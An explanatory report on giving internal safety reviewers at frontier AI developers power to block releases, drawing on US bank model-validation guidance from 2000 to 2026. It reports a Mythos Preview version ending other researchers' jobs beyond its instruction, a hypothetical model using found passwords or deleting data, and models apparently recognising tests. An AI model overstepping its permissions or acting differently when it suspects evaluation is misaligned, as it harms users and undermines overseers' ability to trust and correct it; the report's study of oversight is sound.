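# Giving internal safety reviewers real power to block frontier model releases

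## What it means for a reviewer to be able to stop a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, the few companies that build them have some of their own employees test it for dangers, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or doing things its users never asked for. These employees and the committees that weigh their findings are the company's internal safety reviewers. Their employer wants to sell the model, so it matters a good deal what happens when they object.

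Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They use quantitative models to price trades and decide who gets a loan, and they employ validators who did not build a given model to check whether it is sound. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under this guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until someone has resolved them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. It should reject a model whose deficiencies are too severe to fix. The regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026, but it is still a useful example of how a reviewer inside a company can keep a model out of use.

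### The path from training to release

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, then train it further so that it follows instructions and behaves as they intend. Along the way they save snapshots, working versions that staff can already run. The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own employees and software systems begin to use a snapshot, often for real work such as writing code. The company may then open the model to outside testers or selected customers, and finally to everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company statement from November 2026, follows the same order, from research to internal deployment to external deployment.

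In practice the stages overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes one case. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on February 24, 2026, and kept adjusting the training afterwards. When it published the card on April 7, it was offering the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and staff had already been using versions of it for six weeks.

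A review can sit at any point along this path. It is a release gate if the model may not go further until a named person or body approves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a very early gate, which would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training. Anthropic put a gate before internal deployment of Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, it let only a small group test the first usable version and kept the model out of its agentic tools, in which a model acts on a computer by itself. A team from several departments ran about a dozen sets of tests, and research leaders read its recommendation before lifting the block. The most familiar gate comes before public release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, the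 company does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above the acceptable level.

When reviewers can block a model matters because it can cause trouble before release. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions. A researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, and it ended everyone else's similar jobs too, despite specific warnings to be careful. Yet *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes legal duties that apply mainly when a company releases a system externally. Existing legal texts may also cover some internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the testing organization Apollo Research, covers more than 20 of them and concludes that in most, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

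### Four powers, and one finding ten days before launch

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocol" for the rules by which a company decides whether, how and under what conditions to release a system. The protocol can give a reviewer the power to advise on a release, escalate concerns about it, hold it or veto it. A hypothetical case shows how much these powers differ.

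Suppose a company plans to launch a model in ten days. The model can operate a computer, and a reviewer has given it 1,000 test tasks. In 30 of them, it takes an unauthorized action, such as using a password it found in a file or deleting data outside its assigned folder. The launch manager may be right that the tests were harder than ordinary use, and the reviewer may also be right to answer that customers will run the model many millions of times.

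A reviewer who can only advise can write a memo recommending a delay, but the launch manager decides. If the manager thinks the risk is tolerable, the model launches on schedule and the reviewer can do nothing more. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations.

An escalation right lets the reviewer take an objection past the launch manager to the chief executive or a board committee, who must then take responsibility for the decision. But escalating doesn't delay the launch. If the launch is ten days away and the committee next meets in three weeks, the model will have been public for eleven days by the time the committee meets. It also matters who receives the objection. At Amazon, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities reports any result over the company's threshold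 to senior leaders, including the senior vice president responsible for the team that built the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management.

A reviewer with the power to hold can stop a launch at once and name a condition for restarting it, perhaps that the model must complete 1,000 fresh tasks with no more than five unauthorized actions. A higher body can still lift the hold early. The main difference from an advisory role is that if nobody responds to the reviewer, the launch stays stopped instead of going ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national AI program, includes a hold of this kind. Any employee worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need sign-off from increasingly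 senior people.

A reviewer with a veto can refuse a release, and neither the launch manager nor the chief executive can overrule the refusal. The company can then retrain the model and submit it again, or abandon it. But a veto inside a company is rarely absolute, because the company can usually replace the reviewer or rewrite the rule that grants the veto. The veto's strength depends largely on how hard the company has made it to do either.

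### What a reviewer needs in order to use a power

A company can grant any of these powers on paper to a reviewer who is in no position to use it. If the reviewer's pay and promotion depend on the launch manager, for example, every hold puts both at risk. The bank regulators addressed this problem in 2011 when they described "effective challenge", meaning expert and objective criticism that leads to changes in a model. They wanted validators to have no stake in the verdict and to report to someone with enough stature to get problems fixed. An independent reporting line relieves the everyday pressure, but reviewers also need protection from retaliation, because a reviewer who expects to lose the job over a hold will find reasons not to place one.

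Time and staff are harder to judge from outside, and ten days is not long. If engineers retrain the model by the fourth day and it then completes 1,000 fresh tasks without an unauthorized action, the reviewer can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%. A standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper confidence limit at about 3 divided by the number of clean runs. Lowering that limit to 0.03% takes 10,000 clean runs, and someone has to design the tasks and check the results.

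Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview ran into this sort of limit. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals (aims a model steadily pursues that its developers did not intend) and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic later gave several reasons why the review had missed them. The worst behaviors are rare, so testers need many transcripts to catch them. The automated tester had trouble imitating very long sessions, and a small group could not try as many situations as the whole company later did. The short window also focused the team on the most blatant failures. More time would have helped with only some of these problems. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and said it would repeat it.

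A reviewer needs more access to the model than an ordinary account gives. Anthropic's testers had a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. They could also examine the model's internal workings. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, they found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a possible test, which casts some doubt on how well its behavior there predicts its behavior elsewhere. A reviewer who sees only what the model writes could miss those signs.

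### The three lines of defense

Large companies often divide the work of managing and checking risks among three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to an AI developer. The first line is the researchers and product teams, who create the risks and have the primary duty to manage them. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who support those teams but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, a unit independent of management that tells the board of directors whether the rest of the company is managing risk well.

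A reviewer who judges a model before launch is doing second-line work, and the second line is part of management. Unless the company arranges otherwise, the reviewer's chain of command ends with a chief executive who also wants the launch. Internal auditors have a direct route to the board, but they do not normally judge individual models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes their role in banks as evaluating whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, generally without repeating the validators' work. In the invented case, an auditor would want to know whether the company had ever launched a model while a hold was open, and would not rerun the 1,000 tasks.

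The scheme spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and Schuett cites a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 96% of financial institutions had adopted it. But he found no high-quality study of whether the scheme as a whole reduces risk, only some evidence in favor of internal audit. The critics he reviews have seen second-line staff gradually adopt the outlook of the profit-seeking staff they work beside, or lack the expertise to challenge them. Second-line staff may also not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for creating one at every frontier developer, but concedes that senior management can capture it.

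In 2022, Schuett saw no public sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the three lines. He also observed that technical safety and ethics teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. That is an obstacle to copying the banks, because these teams understand the models best.

### A bank's model and a frontier model

The word "model" can cause confusion because banks and AI developers use it differently. In a bank, it means a quantitative method that turns input data into numerical estimates. For example, a credit model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance of default, and a pricing model estimates what a contract is worth. A frontier model produces text, computer code or actions in response to almost any request. Bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the scope of their 2026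 guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving".

A bank can write down the narrow use of a credit formula. The validator checks the formula against that use, and if it predicts badly for small firms, the bank can stop using it for them. Nobody can list every use of a frontier model. The same Mythos Preview that helps with research can also find security flaws in an operating system. This is also why the launch manager and the reviewer in the invented case could both be right. The 3% figure comes from 1,000 test tasks, and neither of them knows what mix of tasks customers will bring.

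Bank validators can also compare a model's forecasts with what later happened, which is called back-testing. Say a trading model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days the bank expects two or three such days, and if it counts twelve, the model is very probably wrong. AI reviewers can observe milder misbehavior during internal use, but they have no record of the catastrophes that a release gate is supposed to prevent, so they rely on substitutes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, along with the shortcomings of each. The company has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. Banks can lack outcome data too, though to a lesser degree. The regulators acknowledged in 2011 that a model with a long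 forecast horizon takes a long time to accumulate the data for a back-test, and they asked banks to watch for early warnings in the meantime.

Finally, people outside a bank may take an interest in its validators' objections. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) went to its examination staff for use in assessing how banks managed their models, so an examiner could ask a manager why they had overridden a validator. No US agency has standing examiners of this kind at AI developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes, however, that European rules require some developers to report their reasons for going ahead with a deployment. And in November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which assessors from four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models'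 alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. But the pilot is OpenAI's own project, so OpenAI could dismiss the assessors, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

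## The bank guidance on independent model validation, 2000 to 2026

In 2000, 2011 and 2026, US bank regulators issued guidance on how banks should check their models. The guidance describes what the regulators regard as good practice but does not have the force of law. The 2000 text has the clearest release gate. The 2011 text gives the most detail on what reviewers need to get others to listen to them, and the 2026 text drops much of that detail.

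### The 2000 bulletin

By 2000 the OCC had seen several banks damage their profits and reputations because they trusted a wrong estimate or read too much into a model's results. In many more cases, only luck had saved a bank from a large loss. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin to the chief executives of national banks and the OCC's own examiners, recommended three checks: an independent review of a model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of its predictions with what later happened. For a simple spreadsheet model, a bank could have someone else rebuild it from scratch. The two versions were very unlikely to contain the same mistakes, so exact agreement was good evidence that both were correct.

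The bulletin called for approval before a model entered "production", meaning use in the bank's real business. Under what the OCC called best practice, the independent validation unit or an outside reviewer first had to document its tests and its reasons for concluding that the model was valid. Internal audit then had to verify that no model entered production without the unit's formal approval.

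This means a model stays out of use until the validation unit has finished its review and approved it. If a trading desk tries to skip the review, auditors provide a second check, since they can see that an approval is missing without understanding the model. An AI developer could copy this second check fairly easily, because it requires little more than a list of the models in use and a signed approval for each.

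A bank can also get around a review by altering a model that has already passed it. The OCC warned that such changes could help staff evade risk limits or disguise losses, and gave assumptions about future interest-rate volatility as an example. Suppose a trading desk may not risk losing more than $50 million, and its model puts the possible loss at $55 million. If the estimate is proportional to the volatility that the model assumes, cutting the assumption by 10% lowers the estimate to $49.5 million. The desk is back within its limit without having sold anything, and senior managers probably won't notice. The OCC therefore wanted banks to document every change, submit it for independent review, and let only approved staff alter the code. Frontier models raise the same problem, because a developer may keep training a version that reviewers have already tested.

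The bulletin left a lot to management. A bank's validation policy was supposed to reflect its senior managers' view of how much checking was worth the cost. Small banks without the staff for an independent review could have senior managers approve the important models instead. The OCC did not discuss how a bank should pay its validators, or what should happen if the head of trading disputed a refusal. It warned that managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models was "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice", a legal phrase for conduct that regulators can act against.

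### Effective challenge and its three conditions

Banks increasingly relied on models over the following decade, partly because of new rules on how much capital they must hold against their risks. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC issued 21 pages of joint guidance that covered the development, use and oversight of models as well as validation. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017.

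Its guiding principle was effective challenge, the expert criticism that gets a model changed. The regulators thought this depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence. Suppose the trading desk's model understates losses on rarely traded contracts. The bank will keep using it if the validator avoids looking for the flaw because their bonus depends on the desk's profits, misses it because they have never worked with such contracts, or reports it in a memo that nobody acts on.

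To give validators an incentive to find flaws, the regulators suggested tying their pay and performance reviews to how good, critical and unbiased their validations were. They also explained that a bank can't leave validation to the people who use a model every day, because those users complain mostly about the parts that affect their own results or pay and seldom object to errors in their favor. A trader, for example, will protest if a model overstates a position's risk but may never mention it if the model understates the risk.

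Competence meant technical skill and a good knowledge of the business that uses the model. Competence can conflict with independence, because the people who know a model best are usually those who built it. The regulators let developers and users do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and ran further tests. Developers were an important source of information about a model but could not be the only one. Frontier AI companies could divide the work similarly, with the training team running many of the tests and a separate reviewer choosing some of its own.

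Influence is the condition most directly relevant to stopping a release. According to the guidance, it comes from explicit authority, stature within the organization, and support from higher management. The regulators did not treat these as interchangeable. A respected validator with no formal authority depends on goodwill, and even one with that authority can do little if executives always side against them.

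### The powers in the 2011 guidance

The guidance gave validators explicit authority to challenge a model's developers and users and to escalate (or "elevate") their findings. It gave the authority to restrict a model's use to the bank's risk-control staff, a broader group that could include a committee. In the example, control staff could let the desk use its model for contracts that trade every day and forbid its use for the others.

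Control staff could also let a business use a model before it had gone through the normal validation, but only temporarily and subject to other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use in the meantime. If a bank had too little data to validate a new model properly, it had to record this, tell the users and senior management, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. Frontier models usually present the same problem, and the regulators' approach was to have banks restrict the model's use and be open about what nobody had been able to test.

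The guidance did not guarantee reviewers the power to reject even the most seriously flawed models. The regulators wrote that a model with deficiencies too severe to fix "should be rejected", but they did not specify who would judge the severity or reject the model. A bank could give that decision to its validators, a committee or an executive. In the terms used for AI releases, the guidance described a hold and an escalation right, but left each bank to decide whether anyone had a veto. The board of directors was ultimately responsible for model risk and was supposed to direct changes if the risk exceeded its tolerance.

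Internal audit had a wider job than in 2000, because auditors now had to assess the validators' objectivity, competence, and standing in the organization, and whether they had the right incentives to find and report deficiencies. The regulators still wanted auditors to check the records of model use and validation, but they did not repeat the OCC's stricter 2000 rule that audit must confirm the validation unit's formal approval of every model.

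### Judging reviewers by what they change

It is hard to tell from a job description whether a reviewer has influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led the bank to make appropriate changes to a model or its use. An examiner could check what happened after each of the last 50 validations. If the validators had raised serious problems in 20 of them and managers had acted on 18, the validators evidently had some influence, but if managers had acted on only one, they had little authority in practice.

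The test has weaknesses. An effective unit may prompt few recorded changes because developers who expect a tough review may fix their models before submitting them, while a weak unit can collect a long list of trivial corrections. Someone therefore has to read the cases and judge whether the changes were "appropriate", as the guidance puts it, and whether any of them made the business give up something it wanted. This kind of evidence is still much better than a statement that reviewers are independent, and it would work just as well for an AI company willing to open its files.

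The regulators wrote that separate reporting lines could support independence, but that "it should be judged by actions and outcomes". Their reason was that a bank may have other ways to keep a review objective and free of bias. Another reason is that a unit can be separate on the organization chart and still approve whatever it receives, and JPMorgan's validators approved a flawed model shortly before the bank's 2012 trading loss. The regulators suggested looking at how thorough and clear the documentation was, what problems the reviewers had found, and what managers had done about them.

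The same guidance still asked for structural protections, such as suitable pay and explicit authority. Looking at outcomes was a way to check whether these protections worked.

### What changed on April 17, 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods and excluded simple arithmetic like that found in spreadsheets. In 2011 the regulators had described spreadsheets that staff build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk.

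The revised guidance still includes effective challenge. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made, which correspond fairly closely to competence, incentives and influence in the earlier guidance. But the Federal Reserve and the other agencies removed most of the earlier advice on how a bank should give reviewers these things.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
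|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally do not build or use the model and have no stake in the verdict | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Pay | Tied to the quality of validations and to critical, unbiased review | No mention |
| Authority | Explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to elevate findings | "Organizational standing and influence to effect any change" |
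| Limits on use | Control staff have the authority to restrict a model | A possible control, with no named person or unit in charge of it |
| Serious flaws | Keep the model out of use, constrain it tightly or reject it | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Test of influence | A pattern of cases in which validation led to changes | No equivalent |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No set interval |
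| Board of directors | Approves the policies, or delegates this, and reviews them annually | No specific duties |

On paper, a validator with the standing to effect "any change" is stronger than anyone described in the 2011 text. But the new text omits the passage about explicit authority that a validator without that standing could once show managers.

The agencies also stated that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners use such criticism to tell a bank what it must fix. In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner who finds that a bank has no independent validators can't criticize it merely for departing from the guidance. The examiner would have to show that the arrangement is unsafe, unsound or illegal,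 which is harder before anything has gone wrong.

How much this changes is open to argument. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, points out that the 2011 guidance was also formally nonbinding. But the 2011 guidance tied several passages to "supervisory expectations" without a disclaimer, so banks could not be sure how examiners would treat a departure from it. That uncertainty helped validators, because a manager who overruled them had to think about the next examination. On the day the revised guidance was issued, the OCC also withdrew its *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet of more than 100 pages with detailed procedures and a questionnaire for examiners checking banks against the 2011 guidance.

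On independence, the 2026 text says the quality of a validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". In 2011, a similar principle of judging by actions and outcomes came with structural protections. The agencies still mention conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but they have removed most of those protections, along with the influence test that would have helped to show whether those protections worked. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, an article from the financial industry association ProSight, interprets the change as a move away from organization charts and toward rigorous work. It still suggests that outside validators need both the expertise and the authority to challenge a model's owners.

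Validation should still generally come before first use, but the agencies now accept that "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. Sound practice is then to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 guidance also allowed early use, but control staff granted the exception, it was temporary, and a deadline was one of the suggested safeguards. In the new passage, the agencies mention no deadline and do not specify who decides that a need is urgent. If the manager who wants to use the model decides, the reviewer can no longer block its use. An AI company that copied this wording could call almost any launch urgent, since a competitor is nearly always about to release something.

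### Generative AI outside the guidance

The 2026 guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a system trained to predict loan defaults, but not generative or agentic AI. For those, a bank has to rely on its general risk management and governance. The OCC's withdrawn booklet instead called for controls that matched the risk of the job the AI was doing, whether or not the AI counted as a model.

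Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, soon warned that banks must still address the risks despite the exclusion, even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that the agencies had left bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves, especially those of agentic AI. The agencies had acknowledged some of this. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, promised a request for public information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

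The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) asks examiners to focus mainly on what could happen if a system fails and how much it can do without a person. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Uses where a failure could have serious consequences may warrant more independent validation and tighter limits on what the system can do by itself.

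Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates" may support good governance. It also says that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the particular use, and that the framework sets no enforceable requirements or new expectations. The OCC has thus kept the idea of approval points for AI, but it has not required banks to create them or specified who should have the power to withhold approval. The framework concerns banks that use AI, so it places no duties on the companies that develop frontier models.

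### The argument over the revision

The main argument for the new guidance is that it makes validation proportionate to a model's importance. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and 20 validators who each work 50 weeks a year. If they divide their time evenly, each model gets one week of a validator's time. If 800 of the models hardly matter and need only light monitoring, the validators can spend nearly five weeks on each of the other 200. The 2026 text encourages this by asking banks to judge a model's materiality, meaning how important it is given its purpose and how much of the business depends on its results. As Sullivan & Cromwell observe, the 2011 guidance called materiality important but gave banks no framework for assessing it.

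Supporters also expect the revision to reduce box-ticking. The OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, had wanted the 2011 guidance repealed. Its complaint was partly about the whole system of supervision. *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (Bank Policy Institute, 2024) describes examination as a secretive process that fails at its core mission and drives good people out of banking.

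At least part of the burden of the old guidance seems to have come from banks and examiners applying it too rigidly. The 2011 text already allowed a small bank with a few simple models to do much less than a large one, and the annual review it called for could simply confirm earlier work. Yet in 2025 the OCC felt the need to tell community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. Better examination might have fixed this while leaving the validators' powers in place.

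According to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*, some senior model risk executives at US banks opposed the lobby group's call to repeal the guidance because they wanted models to be supervised and audited consistently. They had an interest in the outcome, since the guidance supported their position in the bank, but they were also best placed to know how much they relied on it when a business head wanted to overrule them.

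Their disagreement with the lobby group points to the strongest objection to the 2026 text. A bank that takes validation seriously will probably keep its independent reviewers anyway and may use the new flexibility well, but managers who find the reviewers inconvenient now have more room to weaken them, and examiners can do less about it until the practice becomes unsafe. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a broader version of this worry. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, though the request was not a response to the model guidance in particular.

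It is too early to tell how banks will use the new latitude. The revised guidance was less than eight months old in early December 2026. The regulators had warned in 2011 that risk estimates can become too optimistic when economic conditions are good, so if some banks have weakened their reviews, the resulting losses may not appear until the next downturn.

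## How bank validators got staff, budgets and standing

The 2011 guidance called for validators with authority and stature, but this depended on a bank's managers funding them and listening to them. Regulators had several ways to pressure managers to do so. Examiners could cite a bank for weak validation, and capital rules made validation a condition for using some models. From 2011 to 2020, the Federal Reserve could also stop a large bank from raising its dividend if it didn't trust the bank's modeling. In 2014, the OCC set minimum standards for how large banks organize their risk staff.

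### From an examiner's finding to a bigger team

A bank with 300 models and six validators, each of whom can finish eight reviews a year, would need more than six years to review every model once. An examiner who asks for a list of the models and when each was last reviewed would quickly notice this, because many of the dates would be old or missing.

Under the OCC's 2021 booklet for examiners, in use until April 2026, examiners considered whether senior managers had assigned enough staff and budget to model risk, and whether risk staff could take their concerns to the board. They read the minutes of board meetings for evidence that the directors understood the risks of the bank's models and had discussed them. Risk staff were supposed to tell senior management and the board when they disagreed with a business unit about a risk. If an examiner knew of such a dispute, the minutes could help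 show whether the directors had heard about it.

The examiner then discussed the findings with management and, if necessary, obtained a commitment to fix the problems. Examiners formally wrote up some findings for the bank as "matters requiring attention". The directors, who were responsible for the bank's model risk, then had to ask management what it was doing about them. In the example, the bank might promise to hire nine more validators, which would shorten a full round of validation to two and a half years. Examiners also recommended what the OCC should look at in later examinations, so an examiner would probably check whether the bank had hired the nine validators.

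A head of validation who asks for nine salaries is usually competing with departments that bring in revenue. But once the bank has received a finding from its regulator, it has made the regulator a promise, and a chief financial officer who refuses the money has to explain why the bank is breaking it.

Regulators keep examination findings confidential, so it is hard to tell how often this has happened, and the public evidence is indirect. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on the Federal Reserve's stress tests. Several companies it interviewed credited the tests with improving their risk management overall. They also said they had spent money on staff and other things to meet the Federal Reserve's expectations.

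The OCC's booklet also suggested a way to settle disputes when one manager supervises both the developers and the validators, as can happen in a small bank. A management committee can vote on the disagreement, and the manager typically abstains. An AI company could copy this with almost no effort or expense by barring the executive responsible for a launch from voting on a contested release.

### Capital rules and the price of a low estimate

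Banks have to fund part of their business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Basel II, an international agreement from the 2000s, let banks use their own estimates of credit risk to calculate how much capital they needed. In return, a bank had to show its supervisor that its validation process worked.

The OCC's *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models* (2006), the materials from a workshop for bankers, included an example of how to calculate the capital requirement for a loan. A company has borrowed $10 million on a $50 million credit line. The bank expects the company to draw half of the remaining $40 million before any default, so its exposure is $30 million. It expects to lose half of that if the company defaults. The regulators' formula converts the company's credit rating into a default probability of 13% under stress.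 Multiplying $30 million by one half and then by 13% gives a capital requirement of about $2 million.

If the bank's model estimated the loss at 30% of the exposure instead of 50%, the requirement would drop to about $1.2 million, and the bank could lend the difference or return it to shareholders. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer models with low loss estimates, and also to employ validators its supervisor finds credible, because without them it can't count on using its own estimates.

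The capital rules for certain banks, including the rules on trading risk, had more force than the guidance. The OCC noted in its 2021 booklet that these rules contained binding requirements for model review, approval and validation. OCC officials told the bankers at the workshop that, under the new framework, supervisors would bring some weaknesses in validation to management's attention that they might previously have considered immaterial.

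Even with the rules, validation was hard because defaults are rare and tend to come in batches. A bank can go for years without enough of them to test its predictions. In another example from the workshop, a bank raised all its loss estimates by 10% because its data came from good years. A validator should ask how the bank arrived at 10%, and the bank may not have a very convincing answer.

This leaves room for a bank to bias its models in its own favor. If the developers choose slightly optimistic figures, so that the default probability, the exposure and the loss are each 10% too low, the capital requirement will be 27% too low. Yet a validator with little default data might be unable to show that any of the three figures was wrong.

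### When weak modeling could block a dividend

In late 2010 the Federal Reserve started an annual review of the largest banks' capital plans, including their planned dividends and share buybacks. The quantitative part tested whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe recession. In the qualitative part, the Federal Reserve judged whether the bank's planning, including its models, assumptions and internal controls, was sound. It could object to a plan on either ground.

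According to the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019), a bank that received an objection could not pay anything out to shareholders without written permission. In practice, the Federal Reserve usually let the bank keep payouts at the previous year's level but refused any increase. It announced its objections publicly, unlike ordinary examination findings.

The clearest example is from 2014, when the Federal Reserve reviewed the capital plans of 30 banking groups and objected to five (*Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014*). Zions fell short of the required capital. The other four had enough capital, but the Federal Reserve objected because it did not trust their planning.

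| Bank | Lowest projected capital ratio in the severe scenario (minimum 5%) | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Projecting revenue and losses for important parts of its global business; designing stress scenarios that covered all its activities |
| HSBC North America | 6.6% | Governance and internal controls; estimating revenue and losses for important operations |
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Governance and internal controls; estimating revenue and losses, and checking that loss estimates suited the scenario |
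| Santander Holdings USA | 7.9% | Widespread problems, including governance, controls, information systems and assumptions |

JPMorgan's projected ratio was 5.5%, lower than any of these four, and it received no objection. The Federal Reserve wrote that none of Citigroup's deficiencies was serious enough by itself to warrant an objection, but that together they cast doubt on the reliability of its planning. Supervisors had already told Citigroup to fix some of them, but it had not improved enough. The rule listed serious unresolved supervisory issues among the grounds for an objection, so a bank that neglected an examiner's finding could have its dividends blocked.

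Citigroup had planned to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Fed Scraps Citi's Share Repurchase and Dividend Plans After Stress Test*. Its chief executive, Michael Corbat, said he was "deeply disappointed" (Los Angeles Times, 2014). Citigroup had also failed the stress test in 2012, which contributed to the replacement of his predecessor, Vikram Pandit, according to an article from the business school NYU Stern. After that, a chief executive would have found it hard to leave the quality of the bank's models to technical staff.

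The four banks had until June 26, 2014 to submit new capital plans. At their request, the Federal Reserve extended the deadline to January 5, 2015 (Federal Reserve, *Deadline extension for capital plan resubmissions*, 2014), and it allowed no increase in payouts until it had approved a plan.

The Federal Reserve gradually gave up this power. In 2017 it exempted large but less complex banks from qualitative objections. In March 2019 it voted 4–1, with Governor Lael Brainard against, to also exempt any bank that had faced a possible objection for four years in a row and had not received one in the fourth. This freed 13 of the 18 firms in that year's review (Reg Report's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won’t use ‘qualitative objection’* (2019)). For the others, the power ended after December 31, 2020, except where a bank was still failing at the end of its four years.

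The Federal Reserve made the change because it believed the threat of an objection had worked. In its 2018 review, most banks met or came close to meeting its expectations for capital planning, partly because they had become better at finding and fixing deficiencies in their models. In June 2019 it objected to none of the 18 plans and told one firm to address limited weaknesses (Federal Reserve, 2019). Supporters of the change also argued that an unexpected public objection could disturb markets, and that supervisors could deal with poor planning through ordinary examinations. Two commenters wanted to keep the objection, and one argued that it helped protect the integrity of the data that banks put into the tests.

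The improvement is evidence that the threat had an effect, although the Federal Reserve was judging its own program and banks were also under other pressures to improve. It is less clear that banks would keep up the work without the threat. A bank whose planning deteriorates now faces a lower supervisory rating or an examination finding, and neither automatically blocks a dividend the way an objection did.

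### The OCC's heightened standards

After the 2008 financial crisis, the OCC began telling large banks informally that it expected more of their risk management. In 2014 it turned these expectations into written standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards had a firmer legal basis than the model guidance because the OCC adopted them under a statute that authorizes it to set safety standards.

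The standards covered the whole risk function, not just model validators. According to the OCC's (2025) summary, they specify when independent risk staff should report a material risk to the chief executive, the board or the board's risk committee. The board is supposed to oversee management actively and may use the risk staff's reports to "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management's decisions. At least two directors must be independent. The board or one of its committees approves the bank's framework for governing risk.

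The standards gave risk staff the equivalent of an AI reviewer's escalation right and specified how directors should handle the objections they received. They also required procedures for responding to breaches of risk limits, including when to inform the OCC. An escalation right can fail if the board agrees with the chief executive and wants to ignore the problem, but under these standards the bank's regulator would also know about it.

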